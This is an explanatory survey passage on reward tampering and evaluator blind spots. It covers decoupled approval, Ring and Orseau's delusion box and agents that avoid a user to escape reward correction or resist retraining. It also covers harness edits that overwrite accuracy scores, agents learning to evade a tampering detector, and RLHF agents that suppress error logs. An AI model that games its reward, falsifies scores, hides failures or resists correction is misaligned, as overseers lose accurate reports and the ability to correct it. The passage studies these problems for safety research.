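A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer from 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

A panel of judges can still be useful when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family provided more information than adding a new prompt.

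### Actions, stories and careful evaluations

Everitt and colleagues compare three sources of decoupled feedback. One is the behaviour of a supervisor who knows the true reward. If the supervisor could go to either the kitchen or the shower and chooses the kitchen, the robot can infer that the kitchen is at least as good as the shower. However, the robot learns only about places the supervisor could easily reach from the robot's present state, so there may be too few reports to outweigh the corrupt ones.

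An example with two rooms illustrates the danger. The robot can choose a room itself or let the supervisor influence where it goes. When it lets the supervisor influence it in room 2, it always sees the supervisor signaling for room 2, but it ends up in each room half the time. The supervisor may want room 2 and have only partial control, or may want room 1 while the robot's camera misreads the signal. The robot cannot check its interpretation in room 1 because the supervisor has no influence there. If the robot thinks camera faults are unlikely, it will settle in room 2, and it will lose as much reward as possible if the camera is in fact faulty.

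Stories are a richer source, because the robot can hear them in many places and they can describe any state. It might find a place where it hears only stories that praise it, but reports from elsewhere could outweigh these. Careful evaluations by a supervisor need only one safe place, such as the laboratory, where the supervisor could assess what the robot did in the shower.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful evaluations can realistically overcome faults in the agent's senses, while a supervisor's actions often cannot. They recommend combining several sources. But the stories may all share a bias, and a supervisor can make the same mistake in the laboratory as elsewhere. The theorem also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and cannot change which states are corrupt.

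### Decoupled approval

An agent can also get decoupled feedback without changing places, by asking about an action other than the one it takes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose this procedure:

1. In state s, the agent draws an action a from its policy and takes it. It separately draws a second action, k, from the same policy and asks the supervisor about it.
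2. The supervisor gives an approval score, δ(s, k), which reflects how good k would be in s, including its long-term consequences.
3. The action a moves the world to state s′, which may corrupt the score before the agent receives it.
4. The agent uses the score it receives to make k more or less likely in future.

The score already accounts for long-term consequences, so training considers only the approval for one step at a time. The main assumption is that corruption adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asked about:

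observed approval = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

Suppose a useful action has a true approval of 1. Pressing a button has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives. If the agent currently takes each action half the time, the average scores are:

| Action evaluated | Agent asks about the action it takes | Agent draws the two separately |
|---|---|---|
| Useful action | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Press the button | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

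With separate draws, the button adds 5 on average to both scores, so the useful action keeps its true lead of 1 however often the agent presses the button. The supervisor also doesn't need to recognise that the button corrupts the score.

The general proof concerns policy-gradient learning, which changes the policy in proportion to the observed approval multiplied by ∇log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely. The average change is proportional to

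E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

The second term is a product of two averages because the agent drew a and k separately. Its last factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. This leaves the change that uncorrupted approval would have produced.

Separate draws are not always enough for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. When the agent favours the button, it tends both to press it and to ask about it, so it gets scores for the button mainly when they are inflated. Uesato and colleagues corrected this by giving more weight to scores for actions the agent rarely asks about. With the correction, 98% of 100 runs favoured the useful action more than 80% of the time, compared with 15% without it and none when the agent asked only about the action it took.

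The method is weaker if an action specifically raises its own approval. For example, a personal assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. Suppose the button adds 10 only to scores for pressing the button. If the agent presses it 1% of the time, the average score for pressing rises by 0.1, and the useful action still scores higher. Pressing scores higher than the useful action once the agent does it more than 10% of the time.

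### The 2020 experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on the *REALab* platform, where the distance between two movable blocks stores the agent's feedback. The agent could collect small apples worth 1 each, then open a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

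| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
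| Rewards the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on approval one step at a time, which removed the incentive to travel to the blocks. An agent that asked only about the actions it took collected apples until it came near a block, then moved the block to raise its score. Decoupling largely stopped this behavior. With policy gradients, it reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

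The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The detector had caught an ordinary agent in 98% of episodes, but an agent trained against it moved each block a little at a time and tampered unnoticed in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling made no clear difference on a second task, where the source of approval had learned to avoid tampering. It helped much more on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and four actions. Agents trained with decoupled approval earned more than 80% of the approver's own true reward in all of these problems, while agents trained on approval of the action they took did so in only 35% of them.

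These were favourable conditions. The approval scores came from a neural network trained on incorruptible rewards, and the agents needed about 100 million steps. A human supervisor would have to judge many actions that the agent never took, without seeing their results.

### Related tests with language models

The closest test with language models is in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Its method also trains each step on immediate reward and an overseer's approval, but it evaluates the action the agent actually takes. In one task, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. The model learned to hide clues to nationality in its wording under ordinary training, but not under their method, because the rewriting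 step received no reward from the later decision.

They then tried a variant they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A frozen model made the loan decision, and the result determined the approval for the rewriting step. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, which influenced the frozen model. The approval again depended on the action's effects, so the model could raise its own score. The variant does not test the main idea of decoupled approval, because the model received feedback on the summary it had actually written.

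Farquhar and colleagues say that their method cannot prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that just contains the expected answers to its tests. Drawing the evaluated action separately wouldn't help either, because an evaluator that relies on those tests would approve the program whether or not the agent submitted it.

Both methods also depend on good approval scores. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined this in a small grid world where an agent can block a camera and collect a reward twice. With perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best approval model Heath trained, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low figure may mainly reflect too little training.

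Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study language models trained with an automatic checker that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. They prove that the checker's mistakes can't be identified from its verdicts alone. Suppose it accepts answers A and B, and only one is right. Its verdicts are the same whichever one that is, so collecting more of them doesn't help determine whether making B less likely would improve the model or harm it.

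To fix this, they audit some of the accepted answers, which gives the agent a second, reliable report on them. They then use the audits to adjust training. If the adjustment is strong enough to outweigh the checker's influence, wrong answers become less likely and right ones more likely. In their language-model experiment, the checker's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell, and the audits reversed that fall.

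## Agents that alter their own observations

The majority-vote theorem assumes that an agent cannot change which of its reports are false. An agent that can reach its own sensors may be able to falsify every report. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied the extreme case, where the agent decides exactly what it will observe.

They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also writes a program, d, for the box to run. The world produces an observation oᵉ, but the agent receives

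o = d(oᵉ)

At first, d passes every observation through unchanged. The agent can replace d with, for example, a program that shows a clean room whatever state the room is in. The box stands for any way an agent could control its own input, such as rewiring a sensor or holding a photograph in front of a camera.

### Which agents would use the box

Ring and Orseau compare four ideal agents with unlimited computing power that differ only in what they try to maximise. They assume that each agent has explored enough to be sufficiently confident that the box exists.

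The first agent seeks reward, which arrives as a number between 0 and 1 in each observation. It can program the box to change this number to 1. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), because the agent cannot earn more than 1 in a world without a box. The first value is higher when

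P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists. If it expects 0.9, the figure is 91%.

The second agent seeks a goal, such as a clean room, which its designers had to define in terms of observations. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If cleaning the room takes ten steps and the box can produce a convincing series of observations in three, the agent will use the box once P is above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128.

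The third agent tries to predict its next observation correctly as often as possible. It will keep mispredicting the real world for a long time, but it can program the box to show the same thing forever.

The fourth agent seeks knowledge by trying to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, so it prefers observations it cannot predict. The box shows only what the agent set it to show, which reveals nothing about the world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not keep using the box. Their argument covers a version that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

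The reward seeker can falsify its reward and leave the rest of its observation alone, so it still sees the world. The goal seeker and the predictor have to overwrite what they would otherwise see. This difference matters if the world can damage the agents. Once the reward seeker receives the maximum reward at every step, it only has to stay intact. Ring and Orseau show that, in a simple case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is survival. The predictor has to choose between watching for danger, which exposes it to surprises, and overwriting its observations, which hides the danger.

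Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that the arguments about the first three agents look formal but are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau also call them only "arguments". Hibbard still takes the problem seriously, and notes that the reasoning doesn't depend on how the agent calculates its predictions. According to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward with unlimited computing power, would take control of its own reward channel.

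Hibbard doesn't think the fourth agent solves the problem, because seeking knowledge is a very specialised aim. A hospital, for example, needs an agent that treats patients, and one that only seeks knowledge might not treat them.

### When tampering pays

Everitt and colleagues use diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. In a causal influence diagram, each arrow runs from a cause to something it can affect. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of the agent's actions, through that thing, to a reward. When reward depends on observations, there are two such paths:

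- action → state of the world → observation → reward
- action → how the sensor works → observation → reward

Designers want the agent to use the first path. If the second path exists, tampering with the sensor may increase the agent's reward, but the diagram cannot show that it does. For example, an agent that already gets the maximum reward in every state cannot gain from tampering. Without the second path, the agent cannot raise its reward by changing the sensor.

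One example is a small grid where an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Whenever it steps on a particular square, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to its camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

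Defining what the agent did wrong is difficult, because an agent also changes what its camera shows when it turns its head, and a camera with a picture in front of it still shows what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that an agent tampers if it changes the relationship between its observations and the facts that matter to the task by more than the designers intended. By this definition, the boat that circled in the lagoon did not tamper, because the game counted its targets correctly, although its designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

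### Sharing a sensor with the reward

An agent often needs accurate observations to earn its reward. In the diagram, this adds a path from the observation to the agent's next action and then to later rewards. Taping pictures to the lens raises the reward now but makes it harder for the agent to act well later.

Suppose a warehouse robot works for 100 steps and earns 0.6 per step for moving boxes, based on what its camera shows. If it covers the camera with a picture of neatly stacked boxes, it earns 1 per step, but it can no longer see, and after each step there is a 10% chance that it drives off a ledge and earns nothing more. It can expect a total of about 10 with the picture and 60 without it. If the reward came instead from a second camera that the robot doesn't use for driving, it could cover that camera with the picture and earn 100 without risking the ledge.

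Tampering is more attractive to an agent with separate sensors, because it can alter one and keep the others accurate. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker can do this even with a single stream of observations, by changing the reward and leaving the rest of the stream alone.

Using the same sensor for reward and observation deters tampering only while the agent needs new information. The warehouse robot could park in a safe place and then cover its camera. Ring and Orseau expect similar behavior from their goal-seeking agent, which might hide, remove threats or negotiate with others until it could use the box undisturbed.

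### Rewarding the whole history

Another approach is to make the reward depend on everything the agent has seen and done, not just on its latest observation. The history includes the action that put the picture on the lens, so the reward can take that action into account. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward exists if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The designer can reward the agent for as long as it follows that policy and stop once it deviates. In the diamond example, the agent would have to go up one square, move right, then stop.

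However, a designer who knows the right moves could program them directly. A useful reward would recognise success however the agent achieved it, so it would also have to detect every kind of tampering, including kinds the designer hadn't thought of. Even that reward would fail if the agent replaced the program that calculates it, because the original program could no longer penalise the agent.

### Rewarding the agent's beliefs

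Hibbard's remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He cares whether they are happy and judges this from his mental model of them, so a picture of happy dogs would be no use to him if he knew it was false. Likewise, an agent that tapes a picture to its lens knows where the picture came from, so it need not change its belief about the real diamond.

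In Hibbard's method, the agent first learns a model q that explains its history h. It then considers each possible sequence z of hidden states and averages their utilities:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Here u_q gives the utility of a history and a sequence of hidden states. In one of his examples, the agent can see a switch that takes a new random position every four steps. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly guesses the next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and on half of the remaining steps, so it averages 0.875. It can also choose its own observations, but then it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it has a reason to keep watching.

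This reason depends on the world being unpredictable. If the switch followed a fixed pattern, the agent could learn it and would no longer need to look. Hibbard demonstrates the method with two examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

The designer must also describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. An instruction such as "keep John Smith healthy" works only if the agent can match "John Smith" and "healthy" to the right parts of the model. The description might match nothing, or several things. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model but argues that an agent without one will fail in simpler ways. Its example is an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair.

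### When beliefs change their encoding

A reward program that reads an agent's beliefs has to interpret them correctly. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that is 90% sure the world is in state 1 and 10% sure it is in state 2. One version of its model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward program bases the reward on the first number, it will start to encourage the opposite behaviour, even though the world has not changed. Further training or the agent itself could cause this change in how the belief is stored.

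How an agent responds to a possible change in its reward program depends on whether it plans for that change. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the grid in which the reward program mistakenly gives reward for collecting rocks, and will be corrected if the agent passes its user. Suppose the agent judges future outcomes by its present reward program. If it foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it instead plans as though it would always follow its present aims, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it passes by, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

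An agent that plans for changes in how its beliefs are encoded may try to protect its present model, and could resist further training. If it ignores those changes when planning, it has no reason to interfere with its model, provided that the reward program is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Even then, the reward program must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can earn reward by reaching beliefs that the program misreads.

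Beliefs must also include the relevant fact. In the diamond example, the agent can remove the fake diamonds and see the real one again, so a model trained to predict future observations predicts better if it keeps track of the real one. If the agent could never remove the fakes, the real diamond's position would not affect anything the model had to predict, so training would not encourage the model to represent it.

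### Treating reward as evidence

An agent could also treat its reward as evidence about what its designers value. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. "Wireheading" means an agent's tampering with its own reward. A judge sees the resulting state s and gives the reward u\*(s), where u\* is the true utility function. The agent may have altered its sensor, so the reward r it receives can differ from u\*(s).

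The agent does not know u\*. It starts with a probability C(u) for each possible utility function u and updates on the reward it receives. The value of an action a is then

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s), summed over s, r and u

B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of receiving r there. The update treats r as the true value of u(s), so it keeps only the functions for which u(s) = r. The average of u(s) over those functions is r, so V(a) is the expected reward. Without a further change, this agent has the same reason to tamper as an ordinary one.

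Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that is unsure whether its judge wants it to win or lose:

| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The program can lose on purpose and set its sensor to always show a reward of 1. Only u₂ is consistent with a reward of 1 for a lost game, so the program would become certain that its judge wanted it to lose. It would then value the loss at 1, the maximum, having in effect chosen evidence that makes its task easy.

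Their solution is to restrict the agent's actions. It may take an action only if, in every state the action could lead to, the rewards it expects to receive match those it expects a judge to give:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

After a lost game with the altered sensor, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while C gives it only 1/3. The restriction therefore rules out that action. For every action that remains, the value becomes

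V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), summed over s and u

The formula no longer includes the reward. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

Under this restriction, the chess program cannot take an action that it expects to push its belief in a chosen direction. This prevents the mistake of the prisoner who grew more hopeful whatever name he heard. The program can still learn from a reward that it did not arrange, just as somebody can open a fridge and learn whether there is milk inside.

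In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary agent always fixed its sensor at the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only actions that left its sensor undistorted.

The method has several weak points. Everitt and Hutter prove the result only for a single action and reward. B and C must also agree whenever the sensor is accurate, which is hard to arrange. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving C from a few states in which the designers are sure the sensor is accurate. Some altered sensors also pass the test. For instance, in the neutral position, a sensor that always reads 0 gives the reward the program expects, although the program gains nothing from this change.

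The problem is more serious if one of the possible utility functions is "whatever the sensor reads". No reward can be evidence against this function, because it always agrees with the sensor. If the agent gives it a high enough prior probability, tampering becomes valuable in itself. Designers can avoid this by including only functions that don't depend on the state of the sensor, but to do so they need to know which parts of the agent's model describe the sensor.

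### Reading out what a model knows

Designers could also add a second signal that warns them of tampering. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a person who presses a reward button whenever there is an apricot on a plate. An agent could make a fake apricot, take over the button or change the wiring behind it. A signal that reports such tampering helps until the agent can tamper with that signal too.

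Arbital suggests using the signal for only part of the training. With the signal on, designers would repeatedly give the agent new ways to cheat. They would then switch the signal off, give the agent more new ways to cheat, and see whether it used them. Yudkowsky comments there that such an agent might learn only to avoid interfering with the signal itself. If somebody else started pressing the button, he would have more confidence in an agent that had learned to aim at apricots.

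If the agent has an accurate model of the apricot, its designers might be able to read the answer directly from the model. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center named the problem of doing so "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the system may predict the picture correctly because its internal state represents the diamond as gone. The designers want to train a "reporter", a program that answers questions about the diamond from that internal state.

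The designers can train the reporter only on cases where they already know the answer. A reporter that reports what the system knows does well on these cases, but so does one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two differ only when the camera footage is misleading, and people cannot label those cases correctly. So the designers cannot tell from the training data which reporter they have, although they may have some reason to think training favours one.

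Fabien Roger and colleagues built a benchmark for detecting this kind of tampering in 2023. It consists of four text datasets in which each example has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. A detector has to find the cases where every measurement is positive but the outcome did not occur. It can learn from trusted examples with correct labels, but none of these involve tampering. The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left considerable room for improvement.

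Also in 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could usually recover the right answer, though less well when the questions were harder than those used to train the classifiers. This is evidence that a model's internal state can contain an answer that its output does not give. However, the researchers had trained the errors into the models and knew the correct answers, whereas designers fooled by tampering will not know them.

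### A reward the agent can give itself

The theory so far concerns agents that successfully maximise their reward. Two studies from November 2026 show that a tampering action can also prevent an agent from learning its task, even when doing the task would earn more reward than tampering.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in small grid worlds with a reward modelled on needs such as hunger. In the main task, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. As well as a reward for finishing, it had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started every episode at 0.5 and grew slowly, and a suitable event reduced it. The extra reward at each step was the fall in the total drive,

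D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃², where the h's are the three needs

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no agent could get more than 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 from them.

Some agents also had an action that set all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action, but in only 2 with it. On a second task, they learned in all 20 runs without it and in none of 20 with it. Yet an agent that never finished could earn at most 0.75, while Metoyer found ways of finishing that earned at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts of each task. The best of these reset the needs once or twice and then finished.

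Late in training on the main task, the agents used the reset on between 6% and 27% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent that chose at random among its seven actions. Their overall behaviour was close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Metoyer therefore interprets the result as a failure to learn the task rather than as learning to tamper.

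One likely reason is that the reset removed the guidance the needs were meant to give. The total drive averaged only 0.02 to 0.04 in these agents, so picking up the key usually earned them a reward of a few hundredths at most. In the main setting, 11 of 20 agents learned the task from the finishing reward alone, while 1 of 20 learned it when the agents also had needs they could reset.

A large enough penalty for using the reset solved the problem in this setting. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, 3 of 20 agents learned the task, and with 0.1 all 20 did, although seven still used the reset at least once per episode on average. Designers can penalize tampering only if they can detect it, which was easy here because the reset was a single labelled action.

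The second study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), used a computer search to choose the needs and their strengths instead of setting them by hand. The search tried 240 versions and selected those that best helped agents learn. With the chosen reward, agents solved the same key-and-door task in 20 of 20 runs when they had no reset action, but in only 4 of 20 when they had a free one. The free reset also lowered their average success rate over all of training from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that other agents achieved with only the finishing reward.

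None of the test worlds used in the search contained a reset, so the search didn't penalize rewards that a reset would spoil. Metoyer recommends that test worlds include the exploits designers can anticipate. Both studies used one learning method and small grids, so they don't show how often a tampering action would have this effect elsewhere. But they show that limiting the total reward from tampering is not enough protection, even if the limit makes abandoning the task a bad strategy.

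### Language models that change their own scoring

Some language-model agents improve themselves by rewriting their "harness", the software that runs the model, gives it tools, scores its work and keeps the results. The system tests each new version and builds on those that score best. An edit that changes how the harness calculates or records scores can make a version look better without making it more capable.

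Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a long, mostly harmless edit in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it. They used a language model to audit published records from five self-improving systems. It found at least one problem in 18% of rounds for AFlow, 30% for ScientistOne, 63% for DGM, 74% for HyperAgents and 85% for ADAS.

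In these figures, Wang and colleagues count false scores as well as edits that leave out required tests, use data without permission or attribute a result to the wrong version. Their definition doesn't depend on whether the model meant to cheat, so an ordinary programming mistake can count as tampering.

The auditor also makes mistakes. In a test with planted edits, it found 75% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. A single round can contain many edits. If a round had ten harmless edits and the auditor's errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be just under 50%. The true rates could therefore be well below the reported ones, although the auditor will also have missed some real cases. Another language model did slightly better on both measures, but a small model trained for the task found 83% of the harmful edits while also flagging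 81% of the harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues found that the problems often persisted in the line of versions leading to the best agent. Selecting versions by their recorded scores can produce this result even if no model plans it, because an edit that inflates a version's score makes the system more likely to keep that version and build on it.

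## Training by evaluators who see only part of what happened

An agent can earn a misleadingly high score without tampering with a sensor or a scoring program if its evaluator doesn't see everything it did. A user who asks a language model to research a question usually reads the model's summary but not the web pages it is based on. If developers then train the model on the user's rating, they reward it for how good the work looked to the user.

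### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models when nobody can write down the true reward. In its simplest form, an evaluator compares pairs of episodes and says which is better. A reward model then learns to score episodes consistently with these choices, and the agent trains to maximise that score.

The usual theory assumes that the evaluator makes more mistakes when the episodes are close in value. If G(x) is the return of episode x, meaning its total true reward, then

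P(evaluator prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(x) − G(y))))

A higher β means a more reliable evaluator. With β = 1, an episode whose return is higher by 2 wins 88% of the comparisons. Conversely, an episode that wins 88% of the time must have a return higher by 2. With enough comparisons, RLHF can therefore recover every return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

This argument fails if the evaluator sees only part of each episode. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that the evaluator sees observations O(x), forms a belief B about which episode produced them, and judges by the expected return:

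G_obs(x) = Σ B(y | O(x)) G(y), summed over all episodes y

Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator's judgements as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it learns the apparent return, G_obs, instead of the true return, G.

Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) its average apparent return. The evaluation error is the difference:

error(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

An evaluator who overrates every policy by 10 does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. The danger comes from errors that differ between policies. If π\* is truly the best policy and π′ looks best, then J_obs(π′) is at least J_obs(π\*), and rearranging gives

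error(π′) − error(π\*) ≥ J(π\*) − J(π′)

A policy that is 5 worse than the best policy can look best to the evaluator, but only if they overrate it by at least 5 more than they overrate the best policy.

### A hidden installation failure

In an example by Lang and colleagues, an agent installs the drivers for a graphics chip and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on the chip. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace there. The evaluator would dislike this, so hiding a failure subtracts a further 1.

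An agent that stops after installing the drivers produces the same log as one that hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees this log thinks the two explanations are equally likely. The evaluator then values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which overrates a hidden failure by 3.

The table gives the average returns in this case and in a second one, where CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that such a log hides a failure:

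| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return, first case | Apparent return, first case | True return, second case | Apparent return, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF teaches the agent to suppress errors, even though showing them is better. In the second, the agent should stop, but the suspicious evaluator would take stopping as a sign of a hidden failure. So RLHF teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing.

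Making the evaluator more suspicious would fix the first case. Once it is more than 5/6 sure that a log without a CUDA message means a failure was suppressed, showing errors looks better to it than suppressing them. But no level of suspicion would make the agent stop in the second case. Trying CUDA with errors suppressed produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better to the evaluator than stopping.

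### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues divide the evaluation error into two parts. An episode's overestimation is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent one, or zero. They then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

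- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation and looks better.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation and is truly worse.

Suppressing errors in the first case is deceptive inflation, because it raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5. Attempting the hopeless installation in the second case is overjustification. It lowers the average underestimation from 5.4 to 0 but reduces the true return by 3.5. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did last week and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

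Their main theorem concerns RLHF with unlimited comparisons, where an episode always produces the same observations. If the policy that RLHF selects is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not also look optimal, then the selected policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short:

1. For any policy, the evaluation error equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation.
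2. The selected policy looks better than the optimal policy but earns less, so its evaluation error is higher.
3. A higher error requires more overestimation or less underestimation. With a better appearance, more overestimation is deceptive inflation. With a lower true return, less underestimation is overjustification.

The definitions don't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone or the evaluator to reason badly. The evaluator's problem is that it doesn't know the agent's policy, which here acts as the protocol that determines what appears in the log. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knew the policy and updated perfectly, apparent and true returns would be equal on average. For example, an evaluator who knew that the agent always tries CUDA and suppresses errors would know that a log without a CUDA message meant failure. In practice, the policy changes throughout training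 and the evaluator sees only samples of the agent's behavior.

Better judgement cannot always make up for missing information. In another of their examples, two outcomes look the same to the evaluator and a third looks different. The best action usually leads to the better of the two lookalikes, but occasionally to the third outcome. A second action always leads to the worse lookalike. If the evaluator favours the lookalikes, the second action scores highest because it always produces one. If the evaluator favours the third outcome, an action that always produces that outcome scores highest. No consistent way of answering the comparisons makes the best action score highest.

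### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A training program could interpret an evaluator's feedback correctly if it had an accurate model of what the evaluator believed. Suppose a robot holds its hand in front of a ball, and the evaluator approves because the robot seems to have grasped it. The program could then attribute the approval to grasping instead of hovering. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this approach recovers the true return.

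They assume that people judge episodes by features, such as whether a program is valid or simple. Let R_f be the value the evaluator places on feature f. If λ_f(x) is how strongly the feature is really present in episode x, and ε_f(o) is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after observing o, then

true return of x = Σ λ_f(x) R_f

feedback on o = Σ ε_f(o) R_f

The training program knows λ and ε and has to work out the values R_f. In one example, it wants to write stories for a child called Alice, who has rated four:

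| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting the fourth rating from three times the second leaves one unit of moral lessons, which is therefore worth 3 − 4 = −1. The other ratings then give values of −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for a non-linear plot and 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict how much Alice would like any story whose features the program can measure.

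Suppose the evaluator reviews computer programs and never notices security flaws. The ratings are then the same whether the evaluator likes or dislikes flaws, so the feedback is consistent with a reward function that favors flawed code. Adding one program with a flaw that the evaluator does notice is enough to distinguish these two cases. The agent can then learn to avoid flaws, including the kind that the evaluator still misses.

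In general, feedback determines the true return if the feature strengths of every possible episode are a weighted sum of the feature strengths the evaluator believed were present when giving feedback. Prior knowledge can replace some feedback. If children were known to dislike moral lessons exactly as much as they like scariness, the program would not need Alice's rating of the third story.

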